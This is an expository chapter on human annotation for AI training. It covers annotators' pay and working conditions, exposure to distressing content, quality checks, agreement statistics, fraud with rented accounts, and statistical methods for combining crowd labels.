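In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018), Kotaro Hara and colleagues calculated hourly earnings from records of 3.8 million tasks done by 2,676 workers. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. The average requester paid over $11 an hour, but requesters who paid less posted far more work. The workers had agreed to let the researchers record their activity, so they may not have been typical, and the result depends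 somewhat on how one counts unpaid time. These records are still much better evidence than workers' own estimates of their earnings.

Low pay matters most to people with no other income. In a 2010 survey by Panos Ipeirotis, 12% of US workers and 27% of Indian workers called Mechanical Turk their main source of income. Others used it to earn a little extra. Requesters had no way to tell which workers needed the pay for expenses such as rent.

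Workers also had little information about requesters. Mechanical Turk showed requesters each worker's approval rate but gave workers no way to rate requesters. In a 2013 paper, Lilly Irani and Six Silberman described Turkopticon, a browser add-on they had built, which workers used to review requesters on how well they communicated, how much and how quickly they paid, and how fairly they rejected work. The add-on showed the ratings next to the tasks. Irani and Silberman argued that the platform was convenient for requesters partly because it kept workers out of sight, which made it easy to treat them as part of the software.

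Turkopticon helped workers cooperate, though requesters often imagined them working alone. Mary Gray and colleagues studied such cooperation in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (2016), using interviews, observation and data from four platforms. Workers helped each other with paperwork, passed on well-paid tasks, warned each other about bad requesters and kept each other company. Some of this helps requesters too, because a worker who can ask a friend about confusing instructions makes fewer mistakes. Cooperation also means that two workers' answers to the same question may be less independent than a requester assumes. OpenAI and Anthropic later set up chat rooms for their annotators, where researchers could see and join some of this cooperation.

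### Who decides what a label means

Working conditions also include how much say annotators have in the work itself. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang spent several weeks at two companies that labelled images for AI developers. They found that clients decided which categories existed, managers explained how to apply them, and annotators learned to see the images as the client did. When an annotator was unsure, the usual question was what the client wanted. Most people involved took this arrangement for granted. These findings differed from earlier research, which had often blamed biased labels on the annotators' own prejudices.

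This fieldwork took place at two firms, so it explains how categories reach annotators but not how often those categories are bad. Preference projects show a similar pattern. The annotators for OpenAI's 2020 summaries kept their jobs partly by agreeing with the researchers, so their answers reflected a view of summaries they had learned from their employer. A developer may want that, but describing the result as what people prefer is misleading.

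An annotator with no say also has trouble reporting a faulty category. Someone asked to choose the "less biased" of two answers might think both are biased in ways the form doesn't mention. If disagreeing with the client lowers her score, she will probably choose one without reporting the problem.

### The same complaints in AI work

Paid annotation work for AI models now ranges from comparing two answers to describing photographs of crime scenes, and reports about working conditions rarely distinguish between these jobs. The complaints are much like those of Mechanical Turk workers, although there is often a vendor between the annotator and the developer.

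*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union Communications Workers of America, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews, carried out with the advocacy group TechEquity. The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for waiting. Someone who earns $435 for 29 hours of work and waits another eight hours without pay makes $11.76 an hour overall.

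A quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance through their employer. These percentages are rough because the survey was small and the union has an interest in showing that conditions are poor. According to the same report, workers value flexible and accessible work, like the Mechanical Turk workers who had started because of illness or a new baby.

Pay varies widely between countries and kinds of work. An AFP report from October 2025, published by Dawn as *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*, describes Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five platforms and earns 5 to 25 US cents per task. Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, advertised work for biologists and other specialists at $30 to $50 an hour. AFP also reported that another Scale subsidiary, Remotasks, paid about one cent for tasks that could take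 several hours. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, likened these wages to "modern slavery".

Scale told AFP that it pays at least the minimum wage in every country where it operates and makes its pay bands clear. This conflicts with the workers' account, possibly because the pay bands rest on estimates of how long a task should take, while workers count the time it took. Checking either side's figure would require records of working time like those Hara and colleagues collected. In the United States, workers have sued Scale, accusing it of not paying them and of misclassifying them as contractors instead of employees. Scale declined to comment on the cases.

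Some of the most detailed accounts come from workers themselves. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers in countries including Venezuela, Kenya, Syria and Germany interviewed their colleagues and reported on their workplaces. Mophat Okinyi describes how Remotasks closed thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024. Alexis Chávez writes about Mechanical Turk workers who received gift cards instead of money, which made them more dependent on Amazon. Yasser Yousef Alrayes, a student in Syria, made a film about poor training. These reports can reveal problems that a survey designer might never ask about, but they can't show how common those problems are, because the people who took part had a reason to speak.

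The sociologist Julián Posada began studying Venezuelan data workers in 2019, after a colleague noticed how much of the traffic to data-work websites came from Venezuela. In his book *Platform Extractivism* (2026), he argues that the platforms profit from economic crises, which leave many educated people willing to work for very little. He says in an interview, *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026), that the pandemic forced him to do his research remotely. According to the interview's introduction, terms like those of delivery apps are now spreading to doctors and lawyers. A lawyer paid $150 an hour is far better off than a Venezuelan paid 10 cents a task, but both may suddenly find that no tasks are available.

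### Distressing material

Developers who want a model to refuse harmful requests need examples of harmful text, which people have to read. In January 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had hired the vendor Sama for this work in Kenya. Sama's employees labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech so that OpenAI could train a system to detect such text. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Some employees said the work had left them traumatised. Sama replied that the $12.50 rate also covered managers, buildings and benefits, and that employees could see counsellors. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

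The Kenyan employees were labelling text for a filter, not comparing model answers, but preference work can involve the same material. Bai and colleagues warned crowdworkers trying to provoke harmful replies that they might see upsetting content, and often invited them to ask the model for help instead. Workers who have sued Scale say they had to talk with a chatbot about suicide and murder without proper safeguards. Scale told AFP that it always warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop at any time, and offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline.

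Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia for *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. Asia spent eight hours a day labelling pornographic videos in Kenya, then worked a second job writing sexual messages for an "AI" companion. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress, and his marriage suffered. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which had about 800 members in October 2025. It wants better pay, mental health care and an end to strict confidentiality agreements. Workers have repeatedly sued Sama over low pay and psychological harm.

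These accounts describe very similar kinds of harm, but none gives a rate, such as the share of annotators who develop post-traumatic stress after a year. The confidentiality agreements make such rates harder to study because workers may fear that taking part in a study would break their contracts.

A warning about disturbing content is very easy to add before a task, yet many requesters leave it out or word it vaguely. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 people who design tasks with such content at universities and companies. The designers mostly relied on their own sense of what was upsetting, and often learned only from workers' comments afterwards that a task had harmed someone. Prolific asks requesters whether a task contains disturbing content, but Mechanical Turk gave much less guidance. Many designers also believed that a warning could make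 the data worse.

If a content warning puts off everyone who finds violence upsetting, the remaining annotators may judge violent text more leniently. But leaving out the warning is a poor solution, because people who are shocked halfway through may also quit or stop reading closely. A requester can give the warning, record how many people decline, and recruit more widely if the remaining group looks unusual.

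### Unfair conditions and bad data

Critics of the industry often argue that bad working conditions are unjust and also produce bad data. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* makes both arguments, linking workers' lack of control to riskier AI systems. The two claims need different evidence, and the claim that conditions are unjust is much better supported.

The evidence of low pay on Mechanical Turk is strong, and several independent sources describe unpaid time and psychological harm. These facts alone don't settle whether the work is unjust. Someone could accept them all and still think a job is fair if an adult takes it freely and it pays more than the local alternatives. Posada's argument counters this view, since a choice made during an economic collapse is weak evidence that the terms are fair. Unpaid work, broken promises about pay and exposure to violent material without warning are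 hard to defend even on the more permissive view, because workers can't have agreed to conditions they didn't know about.

The claim that poor working conditions lead to worse data is plausible but has little direct evidence. The best support comes from workers' own accounts. In the union's survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had not been properly trained. Of those who worked under time estimates, more than half said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. Workers are well placed to notice these problems, but nobody has compared their answers on the tasks with those of people who had more time and training.

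In incentive experiments, higher pay improved the work in some tasks but not in others, and guaranteeing payment made it worse. A company that cared only about its data could use that result to justify keeping annotators afraid of having their work rejected. Objections to the fear itself should therefore not rest on data quality, because they would still hold if frightened annotators were more accurate.

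The same remedy can sometimes serve both fairness and data quality. During Anthropic's project, some of the models took longer to reply, so workers paid by the task earned less per hour and had more reason to hurry. They told the researchers, who raised the pay for those tasks. Anthropic also aimed to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage and often gave bonuses to Mechanical Turk workers who lost time to technical faults. The researchers could make these adjustments because they were in daily contact with their select workers. An annotator who can reach only a vendor's automated help page has no such way to tell the developer that a task pays too little.

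## Checking answers as they arrive

Fair pay gives annotators time to do a task well, but the developer still has to check whether they did. Checking early helps, because a model may learn from bad answers before anyone notices them.

### Continuous collection and batches

In OpenAI's 2019 project, Ziegler and colleagues collected judgements of summaries "online", with annotators judging the latest version of the model while it was still training. The system always kept at least 1,000 requests open with the annotators and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run.

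Online collection helped with summaries but made no clear difference for story continuations. A model's writing changes as it trains, so a reward model trained only on judgements of its original writing may score the later writing inaccurately. About two-thirds of the time, annotators preferred the summaries of the model trained online to those of a model trained only on judgements of the original outputs.

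But nobody can judge an annotator from two or three answers, and drops in quality often came to light only after a run had finished. Ziegler and colleagues therefore proposed collecting in batches:

1. Annotators judge a batch of outputs from the current model.
2. The team trains a reward model on these judgements and then leaves it fixed.
3. The team trains the language model with that reward model.
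4. Annotators judge a batch of outputs from the new model, and the cycle repeats.

After the first step, the team can take as long as it needs to check the answers. If it later finds that an annotator was careless, it can retrain the reward model without that person's work. OpenAI's 2020 summary project worked in batches, while Anthropic's roughly weekly updates fell between the two arrangements.

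### What each check can find

| Check | How it works | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold question | The requester already knows the answer | Guessing, misunderstanding the task | Poor judgement on harder items |
| Attention check | The item says which option to choose | Not reading | Reading but judging badly |
| Time on task | The website records how long each item takes | Clicking straight through | Slow carelessness |
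| Repeated item | The same person sees an item twice | Random answers | A bad rule applied consistently |
| Shared calibration items | Many annotators judge the same items | People who differ from the rest | Errors that everyone makes |
| Review | A second annotator reads the answer and the reasons for it | Weak or irrelevant reasons | Mistakes the reviewer would also make |

### The arithmetic of gold questions

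Suppose an annotator has to answer ten gold questions with two options each. A guesser is right half the time, while an honest annotator is right 83% of the time, a realistic figure for a hard task. Two people with that accuracy and independent errors would agree 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²), the same rate as the annotators in OpenAI's 2020 summary project.

The honest annotator has about a 47% chance of getting at least nine right (0.83¹⁰ + 10 × 0.83⁹ × 0.17). The table shows the chance of passing at three pass marks, and also includes an annotator who gets 98% of easier questions right.

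| Pass mark | Guesser | Honest, hard questions | Honest, easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 1% | 47% | 98% |
| 8 of 10 | 5% | 77% | Over 99% |
| 7 of 10 | 17% | 93% | Over 99% |

With hard questions, more than half of honest annotators fail at the strict pass mark, and one guesser in six passes at the lenient one. A 40-question test with a pass mark of 28 would solve this, since about 99% of honest annotators and 1% of guessers would pass. But at WebGPT's ten minutes per comparison, the test would take nearly seven hours.

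Easy questions solve the problem much more cheaply, so teams choose them. For the *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), studio directors picked recordings whose emotion any attentive listener should recognise. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) drew its hidden checks from posts that annotators from every country had agreed on, much as Scale had used items its trusted annotators agreed on in 2019.

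However, accuracy on easy questions is a poor guide to accuracy on hard ones. Two annotators might both get 98% of easy comparisons right, while on close comparisons one is right 75% of the time and the other is guessing. Both would have a 98% chance of passing the strict test. This matters for preference data because much of it consists of close comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues note that pairs of similar outputs played a large role in their training, since both outputs usually came from the same model.

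*Play Favorites* (2025) offers a way to use harder items. Three experts rated each gold item, and any rating from their lowest to their highest counted as accurate. This is fairer to annotators when several answers are reasonable, but it weakens the test. If the experts rated an item 2, 4 and 6 on a seven-point scale, five of the seven answers would count as accurate. Statistical methods can also estimate people's accuracy without gold questions, though they need several answers to each item.

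### Attention, time and consistency

An attention check tells the annotator what to click, so researchers don't need to find a true answer. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) put three such checks among every 30 posts and excluded the answers of anyone who failed two. That rule is lenient, since someone clicking at random would pass half the time if the checks had two options, and about one time in ten if they had five.

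Stricter rules can exclude careful annotators when there are few checks. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), annotators labelling German TikTok comments had to pass 80% of the attention checks in a qualification test. One person passed two out of three and was excluded. With three checks, an 80% pass mark requires a perfect score, so a careful reader who slips on one check in 20 would fail about 14% of the time. Another annotator passed the checks, which test only whether people are reading carefully, but hardly agreed with the others on one of the two questions about each comment.

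An annotator can also pass checks by giving the same answer every time. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people judged whether AI-generated images were harmful. One attention check paired the prompt "Photo of an Irish dog" with a photo of an Irish dog. The researchers realised that someone who always chose "not harmful" might pass both the attention and consistency checks, so they also flagged people who gave that answer unusually often.

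Time on task is easy to record, and very short times are a good reason to look more closely. Long times are much less informative, since the annotator may have taken a break. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) recommend recording how people revise their answers as well as how long they take. They also advise monitoring agreement during the work, rather than checking quality only afterwards, as is common.

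Repeated items catch random clicking, but only if there are enough of them. With two options, a random clicker gives the same answer on half of the repeats. Someone who always chooses the left-hand answer is consistent unless the requester swaps the two answers the second time. Honest people also change their minds about close comparisons. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that inconsistency in two feedback datasets was systematic.

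Each check misses something, so it makes sense to combine them. *CrowdWorkSheets* describes a dataset in which people rated tweets for offensiveness in batches of 40 questions. Each batch included five checks: one attention check, two repeated tweets, and two tweets on which the researchers expected no disagreement. The researchers dropped every batch with two or more wrong answers to these checks, which removed 12% of the data. Few researchers report this much checking. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed papers in which people evaluated long machine-written texts, and found that 22% reported any procedure to ensure quality and 6% reported filtering out poor data.

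### Measuring agreement

Shared calibration items let a team compare annotators without knowing the right answers. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that two people answer the same way. In OpenAI's 2020 project, annotators and researchers agreed on 77% of one set of summary comparisons.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance in the same way as the earlier comparison of the summary projects, but it calculates chance agreement from how often each person uses each option. If two people each use two options equally often, they agree by chance half the time, so 77% agreement gives a kappa of 0.54, or (0.77 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5).

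| Who is compared | Options | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator and researcher, 2020 summaries | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Annotator and author, 2019 positive continuations | 4 | 44% | 0.25 |
| Annotator and author, 2019 Reddit summaries | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Two authors, 2019 Reddit summaries | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |

The correction matters even more when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two people each label 5% of replies harmful, chosen at random, and the rest harmless. They would agree on 90.5% of replies (0.95² + 0.05²), and their kappa would be zero. If they agreed on 92%, kappa would still be only 0.16. Safety labels have this problem, but preference comparisons largely avoid it when the two replies appear in random order.

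Cohen's kappa compares two people who judged the same items. Krippendorff's alpha also works for larger groups in which each person has judged only some of the items, which is the usual situation in annotation:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha can also give some disagreements more weight than others. On a seven-point scale, a 6 and a 7 are nearly the same opinion, while a 1 and a 7 are opposites. Researchers often square the difference, which makes these disagreements 1 and 36. If the average squared difference is 1.5 between ratings of the same item and 4 between ratings picked at random from the whole dataset, alpha is 1 − 1.5/4, or about 0.63.

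None of these statistics measures validity, which is whether the answers capture what the requester wanted to know. Two bathroom scales can agree perfectly while both read two kilos too heavy. If the 2019 annotators did share a standard of their own for Reddit summaries, a team that checked only whether they agreed with each other would have had no reason to suspect it.

Higher agreement doesn't necessarily make better training data either. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the workers who agreed less often did not improve the reward model. They had already dismissed their weakest annotators, so the remaining ones were probably good enough that leaving out their answers did more harm than good.

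Shared items can also help reveal changes in annotators' standards. Stiennon and colleagues kept repeating a comparison between the same two kinds of summary for this purpose. Annotators chose each kind at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that their standards stayed roughly constant too. This test can miss a change that affects both kinds of summary equally.

### A second person's review

A reviewer can catch problems that don't show up in a score, but only if the annotator leaves more to review than a click on the left-hand answer. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes an OpenAI project in which contractors read a real ChatGPT conversation, summarise what the user wanted, and then rate and critique several replies. A bad summary may reveal that the contractor misread the request, even if the ratings look plausible.

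*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents a large preference dataset, used written reasons similarly. Annotators had to explain every choice during training and 28% of their choices afterwards. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the training tasks. The researchers mostly responded to poor work with more guidance, but removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several checks.

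Reviewers who see the first annotator's answer can work quickly, but they may go along with a choice they would not have made themselves. A second annotator who judges the item without seeing that answer avoids this problem, but the project then pays for the whole task again. With either method, the second person may share the first annotator's misunderstanding if both had the same training.

### Honest people who fail and careless people who pass

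Passing a few test questions or failing one is weak evidence of whether a worker is doing good work or cheating. In *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015) mixed two simple test questions into a survey that asked 1,000 workers about their previous tasks. They found that 432 workers failed at least one, and only 335 of the 568 who passed both gave entirely satisfactory answers to the rest of the survey.

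Five experts classified the other 665 workers by their answers. Most of those who passed the checks but answered poorly had ignored an instruction, for example by giving fewer than five keywords. More than 20% were what Gadiraju and colleagues call "smart deceivers", who followed the rules closely enough to pass the checks but wrote useless answers, such as "one, two, three" when the survey asked for keywords. They took longer than the "fast deceivers", who typed gibberish or pasted the same text everywhere, so a minimum time would have caught mainly workers whose bad answers were already easy to spot.

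The experts also found honest workers who had answered well but failed a test question. They made up just over 6% of the people classified, or roughly a tenth of those who had failed. They were the slowest of the groups that failed, so speed and a wrong answer together are better grounds for suspicion than either alone. Gadiraju and colleagues acknowledge that the experts could judge only the answers, not the workers' intentions. The exact shares would differ in preference work, where useless answers are much harder to recognise.

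Excluding those whose first written answer was poor, almost 40% of the workers who failed a test question gave their first unacceptable answer on the second written question, and nearly all of them later gave another. This seems to support checking workers even after they pass an entry test, though some may have given up because the work got harder. The first question asked only for the title of a task, while the second asked for a description.

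Workers can also learn to recognise the checks. A small fixed set of gold questions is easy to remember, and the workers who warned each other about bad requesters could just as easily share the answers. The hate speech study kept replacing its hidden checks with newly labelled posts on which everyone had agreed. In preference work, replacing the checks would also help when changes in the model's writing make older gold questions stand out.

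Unfair rejections are easier to prevent if a person reviews the case before a rule is applied. In *Whose View of Safety?*, the researchers reviewed flagged raters by hand. A mistake on an attention check counted for less if the rater had chosen "Unsure" or left a comment explaining the answer, and thoughtful comments could persuade the researchers to keep the rater's data. A requester can also decide separately whether to use an answer and whether to pay for it. Gadiraju and colleagues paid every worker 20 cents whether or not they kept the answers. This protects honest workers, although the typo experiment suggests that some workers try less hard when payment is certain.

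Some contractors on OpenAI projects review other contractors' work, partly to catch people who let a chatbot do it. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes instructions that forbid reviewers to tell contractors why they are under suspicion, because that would help them hide their chatbot use. The instructions also sensibly tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. But a contractor who simply works fast and often uses dashes will struggle to correct a mistaken accusation without knowing what it is based on.

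### Spam, sabotage and rented accounts

Checks also need enough people to act on them. In 2025 Inc. magazine reported that spam had overrun a Scale AI project for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. According to Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, internal documents described contributors submitting gibberish, false information and chatbot-written reasoning. The project was supposed to use experts, but a former manager said nobody verified contributors' degrees. The manager also recalled 800 spammers arriving in one team, with too few reviewers to track them down. Some people Scale removed reportedly came back by disguising their location.

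Scale called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be partly true, since a vendor can pay for a lot of spam and still filter much of it out. Only Scale and Google could say how much got through. Some of the countermeasures were crude. Staff received memos with instructions to turn away or remove contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Venezuela, which would have excluded honest annotators because of where they lived.

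A few annotators give bad answers on purpose. One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output, but doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters. The arithmetic partly supports this. If attentive annotators pick the better answer 90% of the time, and one comparison in 200 comes from a saboteur who always picks the worse one, the better answer still wins 89.6% of the time. But annotators rarely share the work equally, and WebGPT's five busiest contractors each contributed around 10% of the data on average. If one of them were a saboteur, the better answer would win only 82% of the time. Random answers would have to make up 20% of the data to do the same damage. Repeating items wouldn't catch a saboteur, whose answers would be perfectly consistent, but gold questions would, unless the saboteur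 recognised them.

Another kind of fraud doesn't necessarily produce bad answers. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in annotator accounts, mostly for Scale's subsidiary Outlier. Because Outlier pays more in rich countries, people in Kenya and elsewhere buy or rent accounts registered in Europe or North America and route their internet traffic through a home connection there. When the reporters posed as an account owner offering 40% of the pay to someone who would do the work, six people from Kenya got in touch. One said the Canadian owner of another account gave him half. Some sellers also cheat buyers. One took $100 from the reporters for an account, demanded another $50 and never delivered the account.

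Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification, and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. One of the Kenyan workers said that the way to avoid suspension was to submit good work. If he is right, quality checks are poorly suited to finding rented accounts, because a capable renter passes them. The developer may get good answers but be wrong about who gave them. A dataset meant to represent Canadian preferences might partly record those of people in Nairobi, and the person who passed the screening test might not be the one doing the work.

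Rented accounts also undermine comparisons between annotators. A man who offered the reporters a team of workers said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If one person works through several accounts, answers from those accounts will agree suspiciously well, and a developer who pays for three independent judgements of a comparison may get one person's opinion three times.

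## How many labels to collect and how to combine them

Snow and colleagues (2008) showed that several cheap labels can match one from an expert, which is a reason to label the same item more than once. But asking three people about one comparison costs about as much as asking one person about each of three comparisons. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) works out when each is the better use of the money.

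### A new item or another label

Sheng and colleagues split the cost of data into the price of an item, such as a photograph, and the price of a label for it. If items are free, three labels cost three times as much as one. If an item costs $4 and a label costs $1, an item with one label costs $5 and an item with three labels costs $7, so the two extra labels add only 40%.

The benefit depends on how good the annotators are. If each annotator is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

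p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. The same reasoning gives the figures for larger groups.

| One annotator is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

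Taking a majority vote doesn't improve accuracy when annotators are guessing, and when they are very accurate, labels beyond the third add little. If annotators are usually wrong, voting makes the labels less accurate.

To see what this means for a trained model, Sheng and colleagues took 12 datasets with known answers and reversed some of the labels at random. They trained models on the damaged labels and tested them against the true answers. The better purchase depended on three things:

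- **Accuracy of the labels.** With labels that were 80% accurate and only 50 mushrooms to learn from, it was better to label more mushrooms than to relabel the same 50.
- **Number of items already in hand.** With 100 mushrooms and labels that were only 60% accurate, relabelling won, even though new mushrooms were free apart from the label.
- **Price of an item.** When an item cost three times as much as a label and labels were 60% accurate, five labels per item beat one label per item on 11 of the 12 datasets for the same total cost. On the twelfth they tied.

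Preference data usually resembles the first case. A model can write two more answers for almost nothing, and most of the money goes to the annotator's reading time, which is the same whether or not the pair already has a label. The balance changes when a person has to write the item. If a lawyer spends an hour writing a difficult question about tenancy, a second label comparing the model's two answers is cheap in comparison.

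The mistakes in these experiments were artificial, independent, and equally likely on every item. Sheng and colleagues expected real annotators to make correlated errors and to find some items harder than others. Both would make repeated labeling less useful than the table suggests.

### Choosing which items to repeat

A requester can collect more labels for some items than for others. The simplest way to save labels is to ask for a third only when the first two disagree, since a third vote can't overturn two matching ones. If the first two annotators agree on 72% of items, this takes an average of 2.28 labels per item and gives the same majority label as always collecting three.

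Sheng and colleagues found that repeatedly buying labels for the items that look most divided did worse in the long run than relabelling every item in turn. Suppose annotators are right 60% of the time. If an item's votes split 600 to 400, the majority is almost certainly right, but the item keeps being selected because its votes are divided. Most of the budget therefore goes to a few such items. An item with three votes to none is never relabelled, even though there is a 23% chance that all three votes are wrong.

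A better rule is based on the number of votes as well as the split. Sheng and colleagues combined this with the trained model's uncertainty about the item. With 60% accurate labels, the average accuracy over the 12 datasets was 73.7% when they relabelled items in turn, 76.4% when they chose items by the votes, and 79.5% when they used both the votes and the model's uncertainty.

Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Their system estimated each trainer's reliability and requested feedback only on the actions it was least certain about. It learned faster in most tasks, but the trainers were simulated, and the tasks were simple games and a blood-sugar simulator.

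In preference data, a 600–400 split may accurately reflect what people like, in which case there is no error for more votes to correct.

### Giving better annotators more weight

A majority vote treats all annotators as equally reliable, and Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, list this among its main weaknesses. If a requester knows how often each person is right, the best weight for a vote between two equally likely options is

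weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets ln 9, or 2.20. One who is right 60% of the time gets ln 1.5, or 0.41. If the first picks answer A and two of the second kind pick answer B, A wins by 2.20 to 0.81. The chance that A is the right answer is then 80%. It would take six of the weaker annotators, all agreeing, to outweigh the stronger one. Someone who guesses has a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so that their vote counts for the other side.

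A requester can also use the weights to tell when a majority vote is less accurate than a single good annotator. Suppose three people are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. Their majority is right 78.8% of the time, so asking only the first person would be better. With the correct weights, the vote always follows the first person, whose weight is 1.39, because the other two have a combined weight of only 1.25. If the three are right 75%, 70% and 65% of the time, the two weaker annotators together outweigh the best one, and the majority is right 78.5% of the time, more often than any of them alone.

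The requester still has to find out how accurate people are. Gold questions are one way, but they cost money and tend to be easy. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had found another way almost thirty years before Sheng's study. They were concerned with errors in patient records, where nobody could look up the true answer. Their method alternates between two estimates:

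1. Take a provisional answer for each item, for example from a majority vote.
2. Estimate each person's error rates by comparing their answers with the provisional ones.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be right.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Carl each judge the same 100 comparisons. All three agree on 60. Ana disagrees with the other two on 5, Ben on 15 and Carl on 20. The table tracks the estimates, assuming that each person's accuracy is the same for both options.

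| Stage | Ana's accuracy | Ben's accuracy | Carl's accuracy | Chance that Ana is right when she stands alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 95% | 85% | 80% | 46% |
| After one update | 95.4% | 82.9% | 77.3% | 56% |
| End point | 100% | 80% | 75% | 100% |

After one update, the method already chooses Ana's label on the five items where the majority went against her. This is because Ana agrees with Ben on 80 items and with Carl on 75, while Ben and Carl agree with each other on only 65. If errors are independent, the person who agrees most with everyone else is probably the most accurate.

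A hundred items are too few to show that anyone is infallible. Ana might also have tastes halfway between Ben's and Carl's, which would produce the same pattern without making her more accurate than they are. And if Ben and Carl had both learned to pick the longer answer, they would agree more often and Ana would appear to be the careless one. Dawid and Skene's method assumes that, given the true answer, people's mistakes are independent of one another.

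The full method estimates a separate error rate for every combination of true answer and given answer. This can identify an annotator who often chooses "tie" to avoid a decision. But as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, the number of error rates grows with the square of the number of options. A project in which most people label only a few items may not have enough data to estimate them all.

### A version for comparisons

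Comparisons contain information that a separate vote on each pair ignores. If people prefer summary A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared the two. The Bradley–Terry formula uses this by giving each output a score, but in its basic form it treats all annotators alike. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added a reliability, η, for each annotator:

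P(annotator picks A) = η × P(A is better) + (1 − η) × P(B is better)

The two explanations of floating ice have scores of 2 and 1, and the basic formula gives A a 73% chance of being picked. An annotator with a reliability of 0.9 picks A 68% of the time. One with a reliability of 0.5 picks A half the time whatever the scores are, so that person's answers don't affect the scores. One with a reliability of 0.1 picks A 32% of the time, and the method in effect counts that person's choice of one explanation as evidence for the other.

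Chen and colleagues tested different ways of allocating 4,000 labels across 100 objects, using simulated annotators who were right two-thirds of the time on average. They measured how many pairs of objects each resulting ranking put in the right order.

| How the labels were spent | Basic Bradley–Terry | With annotator reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 pairs, one label each | 84.9% | 94.6% |
| 400 pairs, 10 labels each | 80.4% | 89.4% |
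| 200 pairs, 20 labels each | 74.8% | 80.3% |

Spreading the labels over more pairs was clearly better, and the method could still tell good annotators from bad ones with just one label per pair, because each object appeared in about 80 comparisons that together revealed implausible answers. In preference data, most outputs appear in only a few comparisons, so a reward model has to link the comparisons by detecting similarities between outputs.

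The gain was much smaller with real people. Chen and colleagues had 624 annotators decide which of two texts was harder to read, then compared the resulting ranking of 491 texts with their known reading levels. At each method's best setting, accounting for annotator reliability raised accuracy from 68.2% to 69.8%. The annotators were already fairly good, so there was less to correct. Taking a majority vote on each pair before calculating the scores, which treats a three-to-two vote the same as five to none, gave the worst result, 67.0%.

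The method can also reverse the correct order. When the simulated annotators were right only a third of the time and the calculation began by trusting everyone, it put 11% of pairs in the right order. Five gold questions per annotator raised this to 90%. Agreement among annotators can show which of them belong together, but a few known answers are needed to tell which group is right.

### Three votes on a summary

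Stiennon and colleagues had several labels for some of the comparisons in OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, so we can compare this arithmetic with real preference data. A single annotator agreed with the researchers on 72% of these comparisons, and the most common answer of three annotators agreed with them on 77%.

If every annotator is equally accurate and makes independent errors, the annotators' 72% agreement with each other corresponds to an accuracy of 83%, and a majority of three is right 92% of the time. A researcher who is also right 83% of the time should then agree with that majority 78% of the time (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17), close to the observed 77%.

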